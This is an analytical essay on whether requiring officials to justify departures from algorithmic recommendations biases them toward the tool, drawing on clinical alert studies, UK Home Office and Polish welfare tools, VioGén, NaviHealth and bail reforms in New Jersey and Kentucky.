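For decades, hospitals have used software that warns doctors about a decision and asks for a reason. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact badly with another, the prescribing system shows a warning, and many systems block the order until the doctor acknowledges the warning or gives a reason.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that doctors still overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many warnings concern interactions that the doctor already knows about or that don't matter for the patient, and doctors who see dozens a day learn to dismiss them. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary treatment, reports that some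 clinicians had not noticed the alerts and others had no time to read them.

The reasons people give often tell a reviewer little. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, but 53% of the responses to those warnings gave none, and the researchers rated only 20% as useful to a pharmacist checking the order. Common answers were that the patient had taken the combination before or that someone was monitoring the patient. These may well have been true, but an auditor would learn little from them. Menus of reasons have a similar weakness, as when Home Office staff choose "not listed".

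These figures show doctors disagreeing constantly and typing whatever gets them past the box, but requiring reasons may still discourage disagreement in other settings. A doctor who dismisses a warning is usually carrying on with her own plan, while a caseworker who overrides a risk tool has to set aside the tool's plan. The doctor also knows that her colleagues dismiss most warnings, so an override carries no stigma, whereas each override stands out in an office where staff follow 95% of recommendations.

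Most override reasons are uninformative, but some can be useful. In *Cranky Comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) read the free-text comments that clinicians left when overriding alerts in one hospital system. Of 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, they judged that 62 were broken and 13 more could be improved. The broken rules made up about a quarter of all active rules. Counting comments was no better than chance at finding the broken rules. Searching for irritated words worked better, and 16 of the 20 rules it ranked highest were broken.

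This is the best evidence that overrides can expose faults in a tool, and it came from people who were annoyed enough to comment. It supports collecting comments, but it gives less support to requiring them from everyone, since a requirement mostly adds the kind of entries that Grizzle and colleagues found. Someone also has to read the comments, and nobody at the hospital had been doing so systematically enough to notice that the rules were broken.

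### When accountability makes people think harder

Defenders of override forms can cite an experiment in which accountability made people less dependent on a machine. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the simulated flight task again and found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. But in an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no effect, although pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

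The students had to answer for the result whether they followed the aid or went against it, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to a rule that requires reasons only for departing from the aid. If anything, it supports requiring reasons for following it too.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, explains why the details matter so much. After going through several decades of experiments, they concluded that accountability doesn't reliably improve thinking. It encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience

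- whose own views they don't know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that cares about how they reached the decision more than how it turned out,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who must explain a decision tend to adopt their audience's view when they know it, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they learn that they must explain a decision only after committing to it, they tend to defend it. Extra thought doesn't always help, since accountable people sometimes give more weight to irrelevant information.

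Dana's form does badly on the first condition. Her audience is a supervisor in an office that bought the tool and circulates a monthly count of rejections, so she has a good idea what the office wants before she opens the file, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to click "accept". The form is mixed on timing. The box appears after she clicks "reject", which invites her to defend a decision she has already made, as the opioid prescribers perhaps did. But after a week in the job she knows the box is coming, so it can influence her before she decides. Whether it makes her read the file more carefully or just steers her towards "accept" depends largely on whether she expects the supervisor to be interested in her reasoning or annoyed by the override.

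An office could change most of this and still require reasons. The supervisor could see the official's argument without the tool's recommendation, and judge it before learning how the case turned out. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned a related test. They would repeat their teacher experiment, but tell some randomly chosen participants before they decided that they would have to account for their decision, to see whether this weakens selective adherence. That would test whether accountability for the whole decision reduces one kind of bias, but not what happens when only those who disagree with the tool are accountable.

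### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have given people the same cases and the same tool and varied only which decisions they had to justify. Existing experiments cover some of the possible requirements, but each in a different setting.

| Who must give a reason | The nearest experiments |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's surveys, and the control groups in the medical trials |
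| Only those who depart | Meeker and colleagues on antibiotics, Kraemer and colleagues on opioids |
| Only those who follow | None |
| Everybody | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's accountable students, who had to answer for their performance as a whole |

To isolate the asymmetry, an experiment would randomly assign caseworkers to the four rows. All of them would judge the same closed cases, whose outcomes are known, using the same tool, which would be wrong in a known share of cases. The reason box would look the same wherever it appeared. Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of the ordinary override form. Comparing the second row with the last would show whether asking everyone for a reason removes the bias towards the recommendation, or whether caseworkers just type "agree with tool" and move on. Few managers would adopt the third row, but it would show whether a reason box deters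 people from whatever choice it is attached to, including following a correct recommendation.

The researchers couldn't conclude much from the override rate alone. They would need to measure how often participants rejected the tool when it was wrong and when it was right, and count missed harms and needless interventions separately. They could also ask half the participants for a private judgment before showing the recommendation. They should ask only half, because writing down a judgment first may itself change how people use the tool. If the form mainly led people to follow the tool to protect themselves from blame, participants would abandon sound private judgments more often when they had to give a reason for disagreeing than when they didn't.

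If participants override 10% of recommendations when no reason is required and 7% when one is, such an experiment would need about 1,350 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is larger. If each caseworker decided 40 cases and those decisions had a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need about 165 caseworkers in each of four groups, or 660 in all. Comparing only the cases where the tool was wrong would require more caseworkers.

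An experiment on closed cases would capture the effort of writing a reason better than the fear of blame, because caseworkers in a study know that no child will come to harm and that they won't face an inquiry about why they ignored the tool. A county could get closer to real conditions by switching the form off for a random half of its screeners for a year and following up the families. Some families would then go through the worse version, but on present evidence nobody knows which one that is.

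## What happened in government offices that used such rules?

Offices adopted these rules without a comparison group, so their records can't show how much difference a reason box made by itself. The records do cover real managers, backlogs and people with something at stake. The best-documented examples are from the UK Home Office and the Polish employment service.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

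Most of what is publicly known about IPIC comes from documents that the Home Office released, with many passages blacked out, after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) uses them in a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator. The charity opposes the tool, but it takes its description of the screens from the Home Office's training manuals.

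IPIC stands for "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases". It applies sets of fixed conditions, which the Home Office calls business rules, to pick out people for a particular action, and it doesn't learn from data. The Home Office piloted three sets in 2016, tested a live version in October 2018 and has added others since 2019. The sets cover preparing people for removal from the UK, EU citizens who failed to get settled status after Brexit, moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting, tracing people who have absconded, and referring people to bodies such as the National Health Service, which may then charge them for treatment. Another set is for the centres where migrants have to report regularly. The Home Office has listed detaining people when they come to report as one of the actions IPIC can propose there.

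A manager creates a group of caseworkers and assigns recommendations to it. For each person, the caseworker sees tabs on documents, family, vulnerability, harm and barriers to removal. Under most sets of rules, she should also check the main case databases. She then accepts or rejects the recommendation or, under most sets, can put it on hold.

An official who clicks "reject" has to choose a reason from a menu and can add an explanation in an optional box. The Home Office redacted every reason on the menu except "reason not listed". Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, such as wanting a manager's view. Accepting moves the person towards enforcement, and it is the only one of the three choices that requires no reason.

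The time limits vary more than the reason box does. In the sets for removals, digital reporting, reporting centres and absconders, a caseworker has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. In the set for failed settled status cases, both kinds of decision stand until the next weekly batch arrives, so the limit is the same for both. Under the manual for digital reporting, caseworkers are to reverse an acceptance only if they have made a mistake, but no such condition applies to reversing a rejection.

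It is less clear whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation takes less work overall. A caseworker who rejects one must also update other Home Office systems, so that IPIC doesn't propose the same action for the same person again. But accepting can also create work. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that also rules on freedom of information disputes, that no action begins after an acceptance until staff enter it in the main casework systems (*Decision notice*, 2024). For digital reporting, someone has to set the person up on the system. A caseworker who only wanted to clear her list might therefore gain little by accepting, unless a colleague does the later work.

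### What the Home Office wanted the reasons for

According to the Home Office's removals manual, the reason box exists because explanations help to find faults in the rules or the data. This makes sense for a tool built from fixed conditions. If caseworkers keep rejecting recommendations because the person has a pending asylum claim, someone can check whether the claims are reaching IPIC or whether the rule ignores them.

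The Home Office also denies pressuring staff. It told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that a person reviews every recommendation that could affect a migrant. Once a year it checks a random sample of data from the rules. The ICO accepted this account, but the dispute was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, so the ICO did not have to find out how caseworkers behave when they have a long list and a menu in front of them.

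One manual, for referring people to other agencies, is somewhat at odds with the Home Office's account. It instructs managers to alert the team that runs the business rules if caseworkers have rejected "too many" cases, without specifying how many that is. Privacy International mentions no matching instruction for too many acceptances. The alert could be innocent, since a faulty rule would lead to many rejections. But a caseworker who knows about it may still suspect that her own rejections are the problem.

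The same manual contains the most even-handed check in any of the sets. Managers sample both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either. Staff sampled 100 cases a month, according to a 2021 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which Privacy International quotes. This gives caseworkers some reason to take care over acceptances, because a manager might review one. But managers check only a sample, and they have no written reasoning to read for accepted cases.

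The Home Office's internal evaluation of the IPIC pilot found a higher acceptance rate than under the previous way of working, and that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a case. Only a summary of the evaluation is public, and Privacy International gives no figure for either finding.

Privacy International treats the higher acceptance rate as a warning of rubber-stamping, but the Home Office may well have seen it as a success. It says the programme exists to save staff from searching for the next suitable case. If the rules picked suitable cases more often than the old method did, caseworkers would accept more of them whatever the screen looked like. Because the tool changed how the office selected cases, the rise in acceptances can't be attributed to the reason box alone.

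The finding about "not listed" is more damaging because it concerns the purpose the Home Office gave for the box. Maintainers can learn from a "not listed" entry that the menu is incomplete, but they learn nothing about the rule or the data. The evaluation recommended changing the list. The Home Office had released the summary by March 2022, and a manual from early 2023 still contains the option, though the rest of the menu is redacted and may have improved. If many rejections carried no usable reason, the office was imposing the burden of justification without getting much of the benefit.

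Some evidence of which recommendations caseworkers rejected comes from Duncan Lewis, a law firm that searched its clients' Home Office files for mentions of IPIC. Privacy International says the rejections were in clear-cut cases, where the person lacked a travel document or had an obvious barrier to removal, and it found no sign of anyone weighing up a difficult case. The earlier models predict this pattern when the burden is small. But the files belong to one firm's clients, and out-of-date information about barriers may simply be the most common fault in a rule that runs on administrative records.

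The Home Office could settle some of this with data it already has. IPIC lets managers produce reports on all activity over a week, a month or six months. Privacy International cites no totals of acceptances and rejections for each set of rules. Those totals would at least show whether caseworkers reject 2% of recommendations or 40%.

### A tagging tool with a check in one direction

The Home Office used a second tool to review the GPS tags worn by migrants on immigration bail, mainly people facing deportation after a criminal conviction. Staff must review each tag every quarter. From November 2022, a caseworker filled in a form on the person's offences, health, missed appointments and failures to charge the device. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool then produced either a red result, which meant keeping the person on an ankle tag, or a green one, which meant moving them to a handheld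 device that also tracks their location and requires them to scan a fingerprint several times a day.

The tool could not recommend ending tracking. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether the person still needed monitoring, but the tool supplied standard wording only for keeping someone on a device or moving them between devices. A caseworker who thought tracking should stop would have had to reject both answers and write her own.

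She also had little say over the minimum time a person spent on each device, which often decided the result. The tool set this minimum using a "harm score" of up to 600, based on the person's offence. Someone in the second-highest tier, which typically meant a six-year sentence, would spend 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 months on the handheld device. Caseworkers checked whether the minimum period had passed, but Privacy International found no step at which they could say that the score was too high.

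If a caseworker disagreed with the final red or green result, she could reject it, but the Home Office blacked out the screenshot that shows what happened next. In the quality check that followed, an authorising officer had to approve any decision to move a person to the handheld device and could send it back. If the decision was to keep the ankle tag, the caseworker received a report on the outcome with any feedback. The released pages don't state outright that the officer couldn't reverse a decision to keep the tag, but they describe sending back only decisions to move someone to the handheld device.

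This differs from the IPIC reason box, because the burden was attached to the outcome and not to disagreement with the tool.

| The tool's result | The caseworker's decision | Follows or overrides | The quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Keep the ankle tag | Follows | Report and feedback |
| Red | Move to the handheld device | Overrides | Needs approval, and the officer can send it back |
| Green | Move to the handheld device | Follows | Needs approval, and the officer can send it back |
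| Green | Keep the ankle tag | Overrides | Report and feedback |

The check made overriding a red result harder than following it, as in an ordinary asymmetric justification rule, but it made following a green result harder than overriding it. In the earlier model, such a check moves the line in the same direction whatever the tool recommends, so it keeps more people on ankle tags, including some whom the caseworker would otherwise have moved in line with the tool's recommendation. If the reason for the move was the person's health, a senior official also had to have authorised the request.

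The available figures are weaker evidence about the tool than Privacy International suggests. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended monitoring altogether in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The charity takes this as a sign of weak human review. Staff did very rarely choose to end monitoring, which the tool couldn't recommend. But the law requires the Home Office to monitor people who are liable to deportation unless doing so would be impractical or breach their human rights, so the rate might have been nearly as low without any software. Nobody has published a rate for the months before the tool arrived. The figure also isn't an override rate, which would measure how often caseworkers turned a red result into a green decision or the reverse.

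The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International doubts that it stopped then, because a May 2024 letter from the Home Office to a solicitor mentions a support tool in a client's review. The date of that review is blacked out in the public version, so the review may have happened before August 2023. The Home Office's bail policy of January 2025 still allows for the possibility that decision-makers will have such a tool.

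An earlier Home Office tool sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. The department agreed to withdraw it in 2020 under threat of litigation because, according to Privacy International, the tool discriminated between nationalities. Such a rating can affect a decision even without any rule about overrides. An official who opens an application marked red expects to find problems, and she may find more because she looks harder. If she refuses the application, she seems to be in independent agreement with the tool, although the rating contributed to her decision.

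### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Unlike the Home Office cases, the Polish case has an actual override rate. In 2014 Poland's employment service began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software calculated a person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness" from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age, education and time out of work, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview.

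The profile decided what help a person could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice. People in the first, who seemed closest to finding work, had a narrower range that included grants for starting a business. The third profile covered about a third of the unemployed, who could not use any of the regular programmes. They could in theory join two special programmes or use an outside contractor, but few offices offered either.

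Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed, but they had to type a justification, and a green message on the screen reminded them that the system recorded all changes. In the ministry's figures, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, so about half knew how to do it and had found at least one case that seemed to deserve it.

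The counsellor's correction mattered more here than it would in many systems, because unemployed people had no way to appeal. The ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its possible answers so that nobody could manipulate the result, and it refused to publish the scoring method until a court ordered it to in 2016. Some of the people the researchers interviewed hadn't realised they were being profiled. If the software put someone in the wrong profile, only the counsellor could notice, and she had to explain herself if she corrected it.

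Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the justification as one reason for the low rate, because typing it took time and the ministry could inspect any change. Counsellors had little time. In 2014, there was an average of one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people. In December of that year, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day.

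A heavy workload makes a typed explanation more burdensome, and it also leaves the counsellor with less basis for disagreeing with the software. After four minutes of rapid questions, she may know nothing about the person beyond what she has entered. That would keep overrides rare even without the rule.

In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and his answers. This probably also narrowed the use of overrides, because it presented them mainly as a defence against people who lie to get more help, although a counsellor might equally want to correct the software in a person's favour.

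In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) examined why staff rarely overrode the algorithm even when they were critical of it. Using interviews, documents and statistics, they concluded that the reluctance depended on policy and on how offices were run, and that staff also worked around the system without openly correcting it. Because staff were critical of the algorithm, their reluctance looks more like defensive deference than automation bias. This fits the European Data Protection Supervisor's account of local managers who discouraged changes because they feared scrutiny from above. But interviews show only what staff believed their reasons were. No office seems to have dropped the justification requirement while keeping everything else, so nobody can say how much higher the override rate would have been without it.

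### Discretion that moved to the questionnaire

The workarounds make the Polish override rate harder to interpret, because a counsellor who wanted a different result could answer the questions differently instead of overriding the recommendation.

The counsellor had plenty of discretion in filling in the questionnaire. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although both came up regularly in interviews. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors handled this in different ways. One ticked "too much competition" for a homeless man if she thought employers were put off by his lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another asked more questions until she found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health.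 Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring would have produced.

Conditional answers gave counsellors similar freedom. A man asked what he would do to find work might say he would commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough. The software had a box for willingness to commute but none for the condition. The counsellor decided whether to tick it, and the man couldn't see what she chose.

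Steering someone into the third profile in this way was effectively an override. It left no typed reason or recorded change for the ministry to inspect, and the statistics counted it as agreement with the algorithm. Making open disagreement burdensome gives staff a reason to disagree covertly, though some of this steering would have happened anyway, because someone has to fit a person's complicated circumstances into 22 boxes.

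As a result, the override rate understates how much influence counsellors had, so the 0.58% figure does not prove that the software made the decisions. The ministry also lost information it needed to improve the questionnaire. If counsellors had overridden the profile and typed "homeless", an analyst could have counted the entries and added a box. Instead, the data recorded these people as having trouble with competition.

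In 2021, two years after Poland abandoned the system, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Zieleńska and Michał Kotnarowski published an analysis in the Polish journal *Studia Socjologiczne*, which found that the algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. This rules out the explanation that counsellors rarely overrode the software because it was good enough to need correcting in only six cases in a thousand. It doesn't establish that counsellors would have made the right corrections if they had been free to make them, especially with four minutes for each interview.

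### Where officials could only raise the score

VioGén is the Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Officers answer questions about the victim and the aggressor, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much police protection the victim gets. Officers could raise the risk level if they thought the danger was greater, but they could not lower it.

A ban on lowering the score is the most extreme burden on downward overrides. In domestic violence cases, some needless protection may be acceptable, but the ban also prevents officers from correcting scores that are too high.

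Officers had no way to lower the level the software assigned, so the 95% acceptance rate in the external audit includes both cases where they agreed with the level and cases where they thought it too high. The remaining 5% is how often officers thought the software had underestimated the danger and acted on it.

Critics said VioGén rated risk too low. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported on women killed by partners or former partners after the software had rated their risk low or negligible. A judicial review of 98 killings of women by partners or former partners found that 55 of the victims had received one of these ratings. Most women with low ratings were not attacked again, and a large group with a small risk can produce many deaths, so the figure does not mean that the ratings were wrong more than half the time. But it does show that permission to raise a score is a weak safeguard if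 officers seldom use it. Raising the level means committing to patrols and follow-up calls that a station may not be able to provide, so an upward override can be a burden even when nobody asks for a reason.

In 2025, Spain abolished the system's lowest rating, used when the police had found no appreciable risk, so that every woman in the system would have at least a low rating. This protects women whose risk the software underestimates, without relying on an officer to disagree with it.

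### Targets in place of a reason box

Managers' targets can also pressure staff to follow a tool, even when nothing on the screen does. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth, managed the care of patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. Many were in Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. NaviHealth's software predicted how many days of care each patient would need by comparing them with past patients.

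Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, including dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the prediction was only a guide to the care a patient might need and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria.

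A 1% margin is tight. Suppose an employee looks after 100 patients and the software predicts an average stay of 17 days, or 1,700 days in all. If the target applies to the total, she has 17 days to spare. One patient who has a bad fall and needs another 17 days would use them up, and any further delay would have to be offset by another patient leaving early.

In the earlier model, filling out a form added the same burden to every override. A target adds no burden until an employee approaches the limit, and after that she may lose her job over the next override. She might be right about the patient and still be unable to take that risk. A well-argued explanation doesn't help, because the target is based on the number of days, regardless of her reasons.

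The reporting relies heavily on former employees and internal documents, so it may describe some teams better than others, and it doesn't compare stays before and after the targets. If it is accurate, though, the company could truthfully say that staff were free to depart from the prediction in any single case, while making it very hard for them to do so often.

### Staff who overrode anyway

Allegheny County is the best counter-example, because its staff did depart from the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the county's child welfare hotline after it introduced the Family Screening Tool. For some reports, a technical glitch had fed the tool wrong inputs, so it showed incorrect scores. The call workers didn't know which reports were affected. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown, which let them check which scores the workers had departed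 from.

The tool's incorrect scores created something close to a natural experiment on whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Call workers who always followed the scores would have followed the wrong ones as readily as the correct ones. Their decisions did change after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk.

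The county's original rule required a supervisor's approval to screen out the highest-scoring reports, so some of these overrides needed it. The researchers found that even then, workers were more likely to override wrong scores than correct ones. An approval rule therefore doesn't have to turn review into a formality.

The study can't measure any harm from the approval rule. All the workers who handled high scores were under it, so there is no comparison group of similar reports that workers could screen out without approval. Workers may have caught some of the wrong scores and followed others because the supervisor was busy. Although they were more willing to depart from wrong scores, they may still have followed many of them.

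People might also be unusually good at spotting errors like these. The call workers could look up a family's history themselves, so a very high score beside a nearly empty record would have looked odd. A tool that works as designed can be wrong about a family without leaving such a sign, for example because it has no information on a grandmother who has moved in to help. A worker may know about her from the call, but the score itself won't look faulty.

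Several features of the county's hotline probably made overriding easier than in Poland. The supervisor who had to sign was a colleague in the same office who could discuss the case, whereas the Polish counsellor gave her reason in writing to a distant ministry. The call workers also learned things from callers that the software didn't have, while much of what a Polish counsellor learned in the interview was already in the questionnaire. With only two cases to compare, any of these explanations might be wrong.

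### Why the acceptance rate doesn't identify the cause

The acceptance rate was more than 99% in Poland and 95% for VioGén, but this difference alone doesn't establish that the Polish rule was more oppressive, because very different offices can have the same rate. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 30, giving each an acceptance rate of 97%.

| | Wrong recommendations the tool would make | What the staff do | Wrong recommendations that they follow |
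|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | 30 | Override all 30 | 0 |
| **Office B** | 150 | Override 30 | 120 |
| **Office C** | 150 | Adjust the answers in 120 cases before the recommendation appears, and override the other 30 | 0 |

Office A has a good tool and attentive staff. Offices B and C have the same poor tool, but B's staff let most of its errors through, while C's staff have learned to work around it. Someone who has only the acceptance rate can't tell the three offices apart. The table assumes that every override and adjustment is correct, which makes these offices look better than real ones.

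Even in Office B, the rule may not be the reason staff follow 120 wrong recommendations. They might do so because each override requires a form, because they trust the tool too much, because they have no time to read the files or because they have no way to see the errors. Dropping the form would help only with the first of these causes.

To measure the rule's effect, an office would need to change the rule and keep the tool, caseload and staff the same. The agencies described here have mostly changed several things at once. The Home Office introduced IPIC's buttons together with a new way of selecting cases. Poland ended the justification requirement by scrapping the whole system. Spain's 2025 revision changed the risk levels.

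The Home Office could still use its own records to test whether the reason menu affects how often staff reject recommendations. It keeps IPIC recommendations for at least five years, and managers can look up whether staff accepted or rejected each one. If it removed the menu from one set of rules, it could compare the change in the acceptance rate with the change in a set it left alone. A rise in rejections would show that the menu had been discouraging them. To find out whether the extra rejections were right, somebody would have to go back to the case files, because IPIC deletes the other personal data behind each recommendation.

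## What happened in courts where judges must explain departures?

Courts record each decision and often what the defendant did next, so they are easier to study than welfare offices. Kentucky is especially useful because its judges already had access to a risk score when the legislature added a recommendation, which let a researcher separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

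### Bail rules in New Jersey and Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. In many states the judge can set money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug and gun charges in 2018. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

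New Jersey largely replaced money bail in 2017 with a risk tool that comes with recommendations. The New Jersey Revised Statutes section *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires a judge whose order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" to explain why in the document that authorizes the release. The 2026 statutes still include this section.

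The clause covers release orders, which can depart from the recommendation in either direction. If the tool recommends a monthly phone call, a judge has to explain her decision whether she adds an ankle tag or drops the phone call. A separate section, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons for every detention order, whatever the tool recommended. So when the tool recommends release, the judge can avoid explaining her decision only by releasing the defendant on the recommended terms. If it recommends detention, she has to explain her decision whether or not she follows the recommendation.

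The legislature can also shift this burden by changing the recommendation. According to a directive from New Jersey Courts (2022), court staff must now recommend against release for defendants charged with certain gun offences. Their risk scores don't change, but a judge who releases one of them presumably has to explain why.

The number of people in New Jersey's jails fell sharply around the time of the reform, but this can't show what effect the explanation clause had, because the same act also introduced the risk tool, the recommendations and new detention hearings, and made money bail rare.

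Kentucky's rule dates from June 2011, when the state was trying to shrink its jail population. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options*, a court "shall order the defendant released on unsecured bond" or on a promise to return if he poses a low risk. With an unsecured bond, he pays only if he fails to appear. A later text of the statute applies the same terms to moderate-risk defendants, though the judge must consider GPS monitoring for them. It also requires judges to consider the risk assessment among other factors.

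Despite the word "shall," this leaves judges discretion, because they decide whether the defendant poses a low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) reports that judges could set money bail against the recommendation just by saying something like "flight risk" on the phone to a court official.

The 2011 act was more demanding in drug cases where a conviction would normally lead to probation. A judge who refused release in these cases had to put the reasons in a written order, whatever the risk score (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011). The act therefore required spoken reasons in some cases and written reasons in others. Comparing the two provisions might show how much it matters that reasons are written down, although drug cases differ from others in many ways and the provisions create different presumptions. Albright doesn't make this comparison.

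A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2015) would have required judges to give written reasons specific to the defendant whenever they found him too risky to release. It would also have removed their duty to consider the risk assessment. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of 12 questions on topics such as past convictions and missed court dates. A new charge while another was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official gathered the answers and phoned a judge, who heard only the risk level, not the score, and decided within a few minutes.

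The 2011 law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. It didn't change how officials calculated the risk score. Judges who already considered the risk level should have learned nothing new about a defendant from a recommendation based on it, so Albright argues that any change in their decisions would have to come from something else.

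Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring stayed the same. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those charges to keep the mix of cases comparable.

About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law, judges had released only about a third of defendants without money bail. The legislature was asking for a big change. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4, but the actual one covered scores below 14.

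Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants before and after the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

She then compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. Scores of 13 and 14 represent nearly the same risk, but after the law only defendants with a 13 got a recommendation for release. Judges also heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap between the two groups from the later one.

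| | Gap in release without money bail at the cutoff | What could cause the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | The risk level and past convictions |
| After the law | 12.7 points | The risk level, past convictions and the recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | The recommendation |

Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 40%.

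Officials had to tell judges the risk level after the law but not before it. If some judges had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points would come from their learning the level. Albright estimated how often judges had used the level before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the level differs. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases.

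The effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could be at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. Albright's 2024 version estimated the effect for these borderline cases at 50%.

The 30–40% range makes the result look more precise than it is. It reflects uncertainty about how judges used the risk level but not chance variation, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The estimate also assumes that judges consulted the risk level equally often at both boundaries, and that those who hadn't been consulting it would respond to it like those who had.

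A simpler check avoids most of these assumptions. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge can easily see that they are low risk without a tool. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards.

### Does a lenient recommendation give judges cover?

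Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges. The mistakes people notice are releases that end badly. After the law, a judge who released a low-risk defendant could point to the legislature if something went wrong. This is the blame version of the formal model, but here it encourages leniency.

The misdemeanour result suggests that judges responded to something besides information about risk, but it doesn't establish that they were responding to blame. They may have obeyed a law that told them to release these defendants, or been persuaded that the state had been jailing too many people. They may also have learned something about risk. "Moderate" only ranks a defendant between "low" and "high", so when the legislature recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, some judges may have concluded that these defendants were less risky than they had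 assumed.

Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes. Judges in New York City told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These anecdotes make the explanation based on blame plausible, but they don't show how many Kentucky judges thought the same way.

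A better test would compare judges who have more to fear from blame with judges who have less. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* uses judicial elections to make a similar comparison. Just before a competitive partisan election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which released defendants got into trouble changed little.

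This is good evidence that fear of the public affects bail decisions, but it concerns recommendations to detain, where following the tool is also the cautious choice. It doesn't show whether a recommendation to release would reassure a judge three weeks before an election, when she would need it most.

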